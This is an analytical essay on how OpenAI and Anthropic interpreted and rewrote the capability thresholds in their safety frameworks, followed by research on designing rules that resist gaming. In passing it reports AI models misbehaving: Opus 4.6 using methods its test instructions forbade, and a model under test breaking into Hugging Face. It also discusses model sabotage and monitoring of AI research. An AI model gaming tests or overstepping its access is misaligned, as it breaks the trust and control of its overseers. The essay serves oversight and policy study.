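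This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it does not fit a very strict reading of the definition. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not go through the severity levels one by one. Its plain-language explanation of the designation left out the phrase about severity. OpenAI seems to have read its definition sensibly, as describing an attacker that can break into most things. That makes it harder to defend the unreleased model's lack of a Critical rating with a strictly literal reading.

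Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the promise began to apply. By the time OpenAI designated Astra Critical, it had tightened its controls and was ready to release the model. But in February it had treated a model as High as soon as it could not rule that level out. Under the same rule for Critical, the duty to halt would have begun on 7 August, unless OpenAI had already specified its standards for that level. OpenAI applied extra safeguards during development, as the framework requires for any model that the company forecasts will reach Critical, but it paused only part of the work.

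OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test where people used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might catch many of the requests Astra did not refuse, and OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also warned that the safeguards could stop legitimate work. Outsiders still cannot check whether these measures meet a Critical standard, because the Preparedness Framework describes safeguards in detail only for High.

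### The rewrite that did not arrive in time

OpenAI had expected to fill that gap earlier. In the 2025 framework, it wrote that it expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical. In February 2026, it promised to state its position on long-range autonomy more explicitly in future versions. On 18 August, it said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite.

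OpenAI then released its first Critical model under the old text of its framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes new procedures but does not announce a new version of the framework, and none appears to have come out by early December. Models now have to pass a safety review before each new stage, from training to internal use to release. OpenAI also writes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. It has held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

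OpenAI's practice may therefore be stricter than its written rules. That is better than the reverse, but a company can relax an internal procedure more quietly than a published one.

### How much of this was gaming?

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High on incomplete evidence and gave Astra its highest level, whereas a developer that was simply gaming its levels would rate every doubtful model too low. OpenAI also delayed training and introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A reputation for powerful models may help sales, but that benefit is unlikely to justify the delay and added cost for a company in a close race.

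The case for gaming is stronger given which safeguards were ready. In December 2025, OpenAI had already said it would plan as though new models could be High (Coulton, 2025). By February it had safeguards for customers and took a cautious view of the level that required them, but it lacked adequate safeguards for internal use and took a lenient view of when those were due. In August, it stopped short of calling Astra Critical until it could also say that the safeguards were sufficient. It was still testing the model during those weeks, which could also explain the delay. The February decision is harder to explain that way, because OpenAI applied two standards of proof to the same model on the same day.

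The documents do not establish OpenAI's motive. The words "in conjunction with" were in the framework ten months before GPT-5.3-Codex came out, so OpenAI did not invent the link to autonomy for that model. But it published its reading only when it was releasing a model that would have needed more safeguards under the other reading, so it knew what was at stake. Internal drafts from 2025 might show what OpenAI meant by the phrase. The available evidence strongly indicates that the framework was vaguely drafted, which OpenAI partly admitted, and it also indicates that OpenAI was being genuinely cautious when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. It is plausible but unproven that OpenAI interpreted the rules for internal use in its own favor.

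The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a model under test inside OpenAI could harm an outside company. It happened less than six months after OpenAI had decided that it could delay its internal safeguards. Because the break-in involved later models, it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the disputed safeguards.

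## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for the point where AI does so much AI research that progress speeds up sharply. The company published the policy, the first frontier safety framework, in September 2023 and has revised it at least eight times. Between October 2024 and July 2026, it defined this threshold in five ways. Anthropic's critics mostly object that it keeps changing the text, unlike OpenAI's critics, who accused that company of interpreting a fixed text too generously.

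The threshold reflects a worry that models could speed up research so much that other dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the company has met the threshold. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

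### Five definitions in under two years

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of every revision. Together with the company's other documents, it gives this history:

| Version | Key words | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI systems that can "significantly advance AI development" (the log's summary) | Tightened, by adding the threshold |
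| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Upper level: "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Mostly clarified |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Loosened, by dropping the lower level |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling is in "the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities" | Called a clarification, but ruled out an easier reading |
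| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress", or its models must be able to replace all its researchers | Loosened, by settling an open question in the less demanding direction |

The 2024 revision also loosened an older rule. Until then, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic made that ability a "checkpoint" that calls for more tests and faster preparation. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance and instead took on the burden of showing that each model was sufficiently far from the thresholds.

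In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels with different requirements. The lower level required ASL-3, the company's third tier of security, and a written case explaining how it had dealt with the most immediate risks from models that pursue goals of their own. The upper level required at least the fourth tier, which is meant to stop hostile governments from stealing a model.

In May 2025 Anthropic left the threshold unchanged but loosened the required response, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on theft. Anthropic argued that the danger at the lower level was a model sabotaging the company from within, which security against theft would not prevent. That month it also began applying ASL-3 safeguards because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

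Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both levels with one, which uses the two-years-in-one test. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic had previously used this test for the upper level. The new policy dropped the lower level and the promise of a written case. A new threshold for sabotage and regular Risk Reports partly cover what was removed.

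The April revision resolved an ambiguity in the February wording, which could have meant that AI doubles researchers' productivity or that it doubles progress itself. Anthropic chose the second meaning. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) said that this did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but in the log it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

### What a doubling means

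The definition counts progress from every source, so doubling the rate of progress takes more than it may seem to. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

If AI speeds up only the methods, while computing power still triples, the methods must become 27 times as efficient to reach 81. That is three normal years of improvement in one. If AI only doubled the pace at which methods improve, the year's total gain would be 3 × 9 = 27, or a year and a half of normal progress. Doubling every researcher's productivity might achieve even less, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

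Anthropic also has to compare the new rate with two others. One is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. With invented figures, the comparisons work like this:

| Fastest past rate | Expected rate without AI | Actual rate | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
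| 10 | 5 | 10 | No |
| 10 | 12 | 20 | No |

The second row shows the case that Anthropic settled in July. Without AI, progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI has restored it. AI has therefore doubled progress relative to what would otherwise have happened, but the threshold is not met because the overall pace is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend may continue without accelerating. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it is less reassuring about sabotage, since AI would still be contributing a great deal of the research.

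Other parts of the July wording make the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic can declare it met based on what it expects, before any doubling has happened. It also only has to find that automation is a "plausible" cause of much of the doubling, a low standard of proof that errs towards caution.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the two-level version still applied. Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached the lower level, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, meaning that its scores were too high to show it was below the threshold.

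One of these tests asks a model to make a piece of AI code run faster. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of work by a human expert. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools), more than twice its speedup with the standard one. But in two parts of the code-speed tests, the model used methods that the instructions forbade, although Anthropic did not think such problems changed its overall assessment. The model also solved slightly less than half of 45 hard software problems, just below the threshold for the earlier checkpoint, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

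Because the tests were saturated, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, given better scaffolding and tools, the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely with those improvements, and two said the model could already replace such a researcher.

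Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes. Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with a yes, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. All five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic therefore reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

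Anthropic reasonably asked about contradictory answers, but it describes no similar check on the 11 people who had said no. If two of them had misread the question as asking about a senior researcher, the follow-up would not have caught the mistake. Checking only the yes answers could only move the total towards "not crossed". thezvi also wonders whether the follow-up amounted to reminding people how important it was not to say yes. Nothing Anthropic has published shows that it pressed anyone, but staff have an interest in the result when their employer wants to release the model.

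thezvi has a further objection, which is that 50% was the wrong cut-off. If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, the survey would have recorded 16 noes, even though the group saw a large chance that the model was over the threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it then stood, the company could release a model that was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, or one for which it had the required safeguards. A survey that counts a 40% chance as a no can't show that a model is far away. Anthropic itself called the case against the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and the margin unclear.

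Anthropic also had not decided in advance how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold. It expected only that a model over the threshold would get many yes answers, across most kinds of work. Anthropic had some reason to prefer a survey to another fixed set of tests, since the threshold concerns a whole job and the missing skills were hard to test automatically. Staff reported that the model lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large bodies of code. The survey also covered a broader group of staff than earlier surveys, which had focused on the heaviest users of Claude.

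Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, called the decision "totally against the spirit of the original RSP". He thought the original commitments would probably have required Anthropic to pause development. thezvi agreed that Anthropic had not kept to the spirit of its promises, but thought that the release was right and that the model was close to the threshold but below it.

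The decision looks less like gaming because Anthropic had little to gain from it. Crossing the lower level would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about misaligned models. Anthropic had promised to write such a case for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Anthropic therefore did most of what the higher rating would have required without giving it, whereas OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the higher rating without providing all the safeguards that its critics thought the rating required.

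### What METR found in the risk report

Anthropic relied on the survey again in its first Risk Report, also from February 2026, which argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May, using some material that Anthropic had not published, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. The error shifted the results in the same direction as the follow-up, though a single answer makes little statistical difference and one error can't show a bias. A reader who saw only the published totals would probably never have noticed it.

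METR considered the survey little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse choice of answers and the framing of the questions. Its own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to surveys of this kind. The sample size matters even if everyone answered carefully. If 17% of all Anthropic's researchers would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in 20.

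METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace anyone. There is a hint of this in the survey, where staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100% (a doubling). If the February definition had referred to researchers' productivity, the median respondent would have put the model roughly at the new threshold. In April Anthropic ruled out that reading. There was a good case for the change, because such estimates are unreliable and productivity is a poor measure of overall progress. But the choice had practical consequences, because the model might already have met the threshold under the productivity reading.

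Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a key field. METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* after Anthropic responded with planned corrections, but still found the argument inadequate. So Anthropic was probably right about the model but had not shown it. That fits a weak method and honest error at least as well as gaming, since a company hiding a dangerous model would not usually turn out to be right.

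### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

Two weeks after publishing its case for Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic had described the 2024 version as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 removed that commitment.

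In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it had expected the thresholds to mark clear moments when it could tell governments and rivals that a danger had arrived. Instead, models entered a "zone of ambiguity", where tests could not show whether they were safe or dangerous. Second, governments had turned towards competition and growth, so they had not introduced the rules that were supposed to bind everyone. Third, some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

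Anthropic's underlying argument was that if it paused and its rivals did not, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It considered defining the later safeguards so that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave another reason for weakening its own rule. Crossing a threshold could force expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one, which is the ordinary incentive to game a threshold.

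Williams and Freund first viewed the new policy negatively but came to defend it with reservations. In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use an exception, or drop it openly and offer something else. The exception, set out in a footnote, covered only an extreme emergency in 2023, but from 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. To use it, Anthropic would have had to argue that its own models added little to the total risk, which would have tempted it to understate that risk. Williams and Freund thought it better to be honest about a promise the company would not keep.

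They still had several concerns. The pledge had made releasing a dangerous model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and if Anthropic admits high risk in a Risk Report while defending a release, that will not cause the same alarm. Many people had believed the pledge was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Other companies might copy the weaker promises without publishing similar reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

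The new policy narrows the promise to delay to two cases. First, if Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a model over the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, Anthropic will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race between companies that reveal little about their safeguards.

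### Rewriting a rule as it begins to bind

Critics argue that a company has not really committed itself to anything if it can rewrite a threshold once it gets close. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI's reading of its framework, listed the loss of Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop among his complaints about the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying its model Mythos, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

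The dates support the critics. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that near-future models could "with high probability" cross the lower research level. It abolished that level the same month, so it knew then that its next models were likely to cross it. Anthropic does not deny this, and said in its announcement that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels.

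Anthropic had shown signs of the same habit earlier. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of the tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It first responded to the missed deadline by extending it to six months in its new policy. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests and judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, both of which may be true.

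Critics have a clearer example in Anthropic's change to another threshold. In February 2026 the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them. In May Anthropic changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. By August it judged that its models might significantly help such people but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The models therefore seem to have met that part of the old threshold. But the old threshold also required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, so it is uncertain whether they would have crossed it. The new one requires only comparable damage, which makes it easier to reach in that respect.

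Anthropic acknowledged that it removed its pledge partly to avoid having to pause. Its defence against a charge of gaming is that a pause by one company would no longer have made the world safer, so the old response no longer served its purpose. This depends on a debatable judgement about how rivals would behave, which nobody can test without a pause. The evidence shows that Anthropic loosened its commitment deliberately and publicly explained why, but it can't show whether the company would have found the same reasons convincing if the pledge had been easy to keep.

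The repeated changes to the research threshold are easier to defend. Each responded to a real ambiguity, and Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But on the two questions Anthropic settled in April and July, it chose the reading that made the threshold harder to reach.

### From "not met" to "met"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models up to 15 July. SiliconANGLE reported that the company concluded AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's research had become significantly faster, and its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had gained the power in April to request an outside review but had not used it, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

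The position changed in the autumn, while Anthropic was preparing to go public. In an amended prospectus, the company told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. It also admitted that it had not always noticed large accelerations immediately and might miss one again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes two statements from November that seem contradictory, and points out that both can be true because one is about a single model and the other about where Anthropic's research is heading. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a second amendment to the prospectus, filed the next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what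 we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

The policy's wording allows a company to cross the threshold without having a model that crosses it. In February the threshold was about what a model could do, but since July it has also been about the pace of progress, which is a property of the company and its research. Some of the consequences still depend on a model crossing the threshold. Anthropic must have outsiders review a heavily redacted Risk Report when the report covers such a model. On a literal reading, the November announcement did not trigger this requirement, although Anthropic separately plans an outside review of its reports at this threshold.

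The announcement is evidence against the simplest charge of gaming, since a company trying to avoid the threshold would have waited for proof. But by then, declaring the threshold met committed Anthropic to much less than it would have under the old policy. The attached plans include ambitious security projects, closer monitoring of Anthropic's own research and better attempts to break its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the last of these as complete in October, before the announcement. Anthropic also had a legal reason to speak early, because investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus.

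Anthropic had argued that the old pledge discouraged it from declaring thresholds crossed, and it declared this one crossed less than nine months after dropping the pledge. The timing fits Anthropic's argument, but it fits the critics' equally well, because a company can easily admit to crossing a threshold that requires little of it.

In a post on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei described the delay as a voluntary step to hold the company to a higher standard of safety.

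### Could an outsider check the figures?

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In September it put the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Outsiders can't confirm this without seeing which tasks Anthropic counted, how it weighted them and how it distinguished leading from helping. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings. This goes further than banks calculating their own risk scores, because Claude helps to rate its own contribution.

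Even an accurate index would not show whether research had doubled in speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To reach double speed, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. This is possible because Claude helps with much of that work too, but the index does not count that help. Faster research also does not translate directly into faster progress.

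The twofold test is even harder to check, because nobody, including Anthropic, can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Outsiders can use public scores to estimate how fast released models improve, but they can't see unreleased ones. A small difference in the estimate of progress without AI can change the result. If capabilities rose by 18 points in a year, an estimate of 9 points without AI means progress doubled, but an estimate of 10 means it was only 1.8 times as fast.

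METR has come closest to providing an outside check. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and that METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is close enough to the threshold to make Anthropic's expectation believable, but no one can be sure which side of it the company is on. The finding also seems to cover only one of the policy's two comparisons, the one with progress without AI.

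If Anthropic's next few models do not improve at twice the old rate, its November announcement may have been premature. But the waiting period and the delayed training run should also slow progress, so the lack of acceleration would not prove that the company was wrong to expect it.

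## What makes a threshold rule harder to game

Outsiders can do little about a threshold like Anthropic's once the score depends on figures that only the company has. Most remedies have to be part of the rule's design, and they change either how much a scorer gains from moving a case or how hard the case is to move. In the basic model, a scorer gains 100 by moving a case across the threshold and loses 10 for each point of movement, so every case within 10 points is worth moving.

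### Fines and gradual responses

Suppose an auditor catches one altered case in five and fines the scorer 300. The expected fine is 60, which shrinks the window from 10 points to (100 − 60)/10 = 4. If the auditor also cancels the benefit in the cases it catches, the scorer keeps the 100 only four times in five, so the expected benefit falls to 80 and the window shrinks to (80 − 60)/10 = 2. An auditor who caught one case in three would close the window even without cancelling the benefit, because the expected fine would equal the benefit.

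Fines work best against altered inputs, such as a hidden refrigerator, because an auditor can check for them. They do little about a doctor who actually inserted a balloon pump, or a company that reads an ambiguous clause in its own favour, because nobody can prove that anything was false. Fines also harm honest scorers when auditors make mistakes. If the auditor wrongly fines one honest case in 50, each honest scorer loses 6 on average. The earlier cases offer no real test of fines, since none of the 62 irregularities that Colombian residents reported in a year had legal consequences.

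A threshold rule is also harder to game if the response grows gradually. If the response rises by 2 per point instead of jumping by 100 at the threshold, a scorer who spends 10 to move a case by one point gains only 2, so there is no reason to move it. The output floor for banks also reduces the gain by limiting how much capital a favourable estimate can save.

A gradual response works less well when small changes, such as rounding a figure down, take almost no effort. Larger changes, such as inventing a different household, take much more. Suppose that moving a case by d points takes d² units of effort, so one point takes 1 unit and ten points take 100. If each point is worth 2 units to the scorer under the gradual rule, the net gain is 2d − d², which is largest at one point, so everyone moves their case by one point. The rule has replaced large distortions near the threshold with a small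 distortion everywhere. That is usually a good trade, and if everyone moved by the same amount, the institution could subtract it.

Some responses are also hard to divide into steps, since a patient either gets a heart transplant or doesn't. AI developers can act more gradually by releasing a model to a few testers first and widening access as the evidence improves.

### Why a decision should depend less on the score

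People differ in how well they can game a score, so an institution can't simply subtract the gaming. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how strongly a decision should depend on a score in that situation. In their model, each person has a true value η, which the decision-maker wants to match, and a gaming ability γ. The decision is Y = βx + β₀, where x is the person's score and β is how sensitive the decision is to it. People respond by changing their scores to

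x = η + mβγ

where m reflects how easy the score is to manipulate. Someone who scores 70 might truly be at 70, or might be at 60 and good at gaming. The more the decision depends on the score, the more people game it, and the less the score reveals about them.

A naive decision-maker looks at data from before the rule existed, finds that scores match true values, and sets β to 1. People then start gaming, so the old data no longer show how scores relate to true values. The decision-maker can estimate β again from the new data, and repeat this until the estimate equals the β already in use. In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, this happens when β is 0.7. They show that the decision-maker does even better with a lower β, such as 0.6.

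Some added numbers show how much this matters. Let m be 1, let true values have a variance of 1, and let gaming ability have a variance of 0.875 and be unrelated to true values. (The 0.875 reproduces their 0.7.) The data then support a β of 1/(1 + 0.875β²), and the average squared error is (1 − β)² + 0.875β⁴:

| β in the rule | β that the resulting data support | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
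| 0 (ignore the score) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 (naive) | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 (rule and data agree) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

At 0.7, the decision-maker is already making the best use of the data, so going slightly lower loses almost nothing, while less gaming immediately improves the data. Most of the improvement in this example comes from going from 1 to 0.7, and going below 0.7 adds only a little.

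The last step is also difficult to maintain. When the rule uses 0.6, the new data support using 0.76, and an institution that keeps updating will drift back to 0.7. To stay at 0.6, it has to commit to ignoring part of what its data show. A company in a competitive market may be unable to do that, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose out to banks that don't. Frankel and Kartik suggest a government might have to step in.

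This theoretical result assumes that gaming produces nothing useful, that the decision-maker cares only about accuracy, and that the decision changes smoothly with the score. For a sharp threshold, the closest equivalent is probably to attach a smaller consequence to crossing it and base the rest of the decision on other evidence.

### Random thresholds and uncertain rewards

Drawing the cut-off at random can make a sharp threshold more gradual. Suppose an institution collects all the scores and then draws the cut-off from a 20-point range. Within that range, moving a score by one point raises the chance of crossing by one in 20. If crossing is worth 100, that gain is worth 5, which is less than the 10 it takes in effort to move a point, so nobody has a reason to move. With a 5-point range, each point would be worth 20, and gaming would be worthwhile again.

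The drawback is that a random draw could treat two identical families differently. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg, who argue that random allocation can make decisions more accurate, but that would be little comfort to a family that loses its health insurance.

According to Frankel and Kartik, a 2018 paper by Ederer, Holden and Meyer examines how random rewards can reduce gaming and improve effort when people have several tasks. For example, an employee might have ten hours to divide between two tasks, with each task's result equal to the square root of the hours spent on it. If the employee knows that only the first task counts, they will spend all ten hours on it. If a coin toss afterwards decides which task counts, spending ten hours on one task produces 3.2 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.6. Spending five hours on each produces 2.2 whichever task counts,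 so the employee has a reason to do both.

An outside tester could use the same idea by waiting until an AI developer has handed over its model before choosing which tests count. A developer that wanted a low score would then have to weaken the model on every test the tester might choose. This fails if the developer chooses the tests. Banks and AI developers often write their own tests, so keeping those tests from the public doesn't hide them from the people with a motive to game them.

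### An experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested whether a rule can still work after people learn exactly how it scores them. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how people used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. Lenders in Kenya use similar apps to calculate credit scores. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead.

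In the first stage, they measured how easily people could change their habits. Participants had no incentive to change in some weeks, while in others the app offered each of them a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text message sent. According to a later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), the number of texts sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people called during the working day. The most adaptable tenth of participants found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as the least adaptable tenth.

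In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers compared a standard scoring rule with a "robust" one that took the first-stage measurements into account. At random, some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator that showed what they would earn. These were the two rules for guessing income in the 2020 version:

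| Behaviour | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each outgoing call | +0.63 cents | +0.54 cents |
| Each text sent | −0.40 cents | −0.11 cents |
| Each text received | +0.07 cents | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.12 cents |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. Calls are relatively hard to fake, so the robust rule kept most of their weight, but it cut the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters, from 0.395 to 0.107 cents per text. In the researchers' model, the change in a person's behaviour equals the reward per action divided by how hard that action is to change. That difficulty was 0.035 for sent texts, so the standard rule would lead an average person to send about 11 fewer texts a week, compared with about 3 fewer under the robust rule.

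Here are the average errors (root mean squared, in dollars) across guesses about income, intelligence and overall phone activity:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Formula disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23% and the robust rule's by 13%. Björkegren and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which the disclosed robust rule's error was 8% higher than the hidden standard rule's.

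The 2023 draft of the study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), reports that disclosure made the standard rule 17% worse and the robust rule 6% worse. In the 2025 version, the figures are 23% and 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The robust rule's advantage appears in all three versions, but its size is uncertain.

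The experiment is the best evidence here that designers can anticipate gaming when they write a rule, though it was an easy test in some ways. Participants earned a few dollars a week and broke no rules by changing their habits, so they had less at stake than a family seeking health insurance. The payments also rose smoothly with the score, so there was no cut-off to aim at. And phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income to begin with.

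Few institutions could repeat the first stage, because it requires paying hundreds of people at random. Asking people how they would respond is cheaper. The August 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) compares the expected errors of disclosed rules built in different ways. For income, the error was $3.88 for the standard rule, $3.64 for a robust rule based on survey answers, and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. The survey therefore captured about four fifths of the improvement for income, but none of it for intelligence. These figures are predictions from the researchers' model, because they did not test the survey-based rules on participants.

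### Secrecy and the right to know the rule

Secrecy worked fairly well in Kenya. According to the 2025 version, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction when participants did not know the formula, while 75% went in the right direction when they did. Both hidden rules were also more accurate than either disclosed rule.

But the experiment kept its hidden formulas secret unusually well. Participants who had seen the formula for one target, such as income, never received a hidden challenge for the same target afterwards. In Colombia, municipal staff could calculate preliminary scores and find out which answers lowered them. A lender's customers can share what they learn for years. If a formula leaks, a rule that relied on secrecy can become much less accurate without warning, so Björkegren and colleagues recommend the robust method even for institutions that intend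 to keep the formula hidden.

People also have a strong claim to know how an institution judges them. European data protection law gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. A family needs to see the formula to notice that an interviewer recorded the wrong kind of floor. If disclosure makes a robust rule about a tenth less accurate, that loss may be reasonable to accept so that people can find such mistakes. Disclosure would be harder to accept if the only option were the standard rule, with its 23% loss of accuracy.

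An institution can publish the formula but keep its checking methods secret. Colombian families could then know how many points a washing machine adds to their score without knowing which databases the government will compare with their answers. For AI models, the public needs to know the threshold, the scoring method and the required safeguards, but not the test questions, which the developer shouldn't have before the test either.

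### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A density test like the one in Colombia needs many cases, but an AI developer releases only a handful of major models a year, and few of them are near any particular threshold. Suppose ten models land close to a threshold and seven of them fall on the favoured side. A fair coin gives at least seven heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time, so this pattern would be weak evidence of gaming.

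An outside evaluator can learn more from a single model by comparing its own result with the developer's, much as the German banking study compared two banks' estimates for the same firm. The comparison can expose altered inputs and weak testing. It helps less when a definition is disputed, because the evaluator may agree with every measurement and still not know what "well-defended" means.

Arrangements for such checks were still new in 2026. Illinois legislators took up outside audits in Senate Bill 315, and California legislators did so in a law on auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's first assessors do not yet check its models' capability levels.

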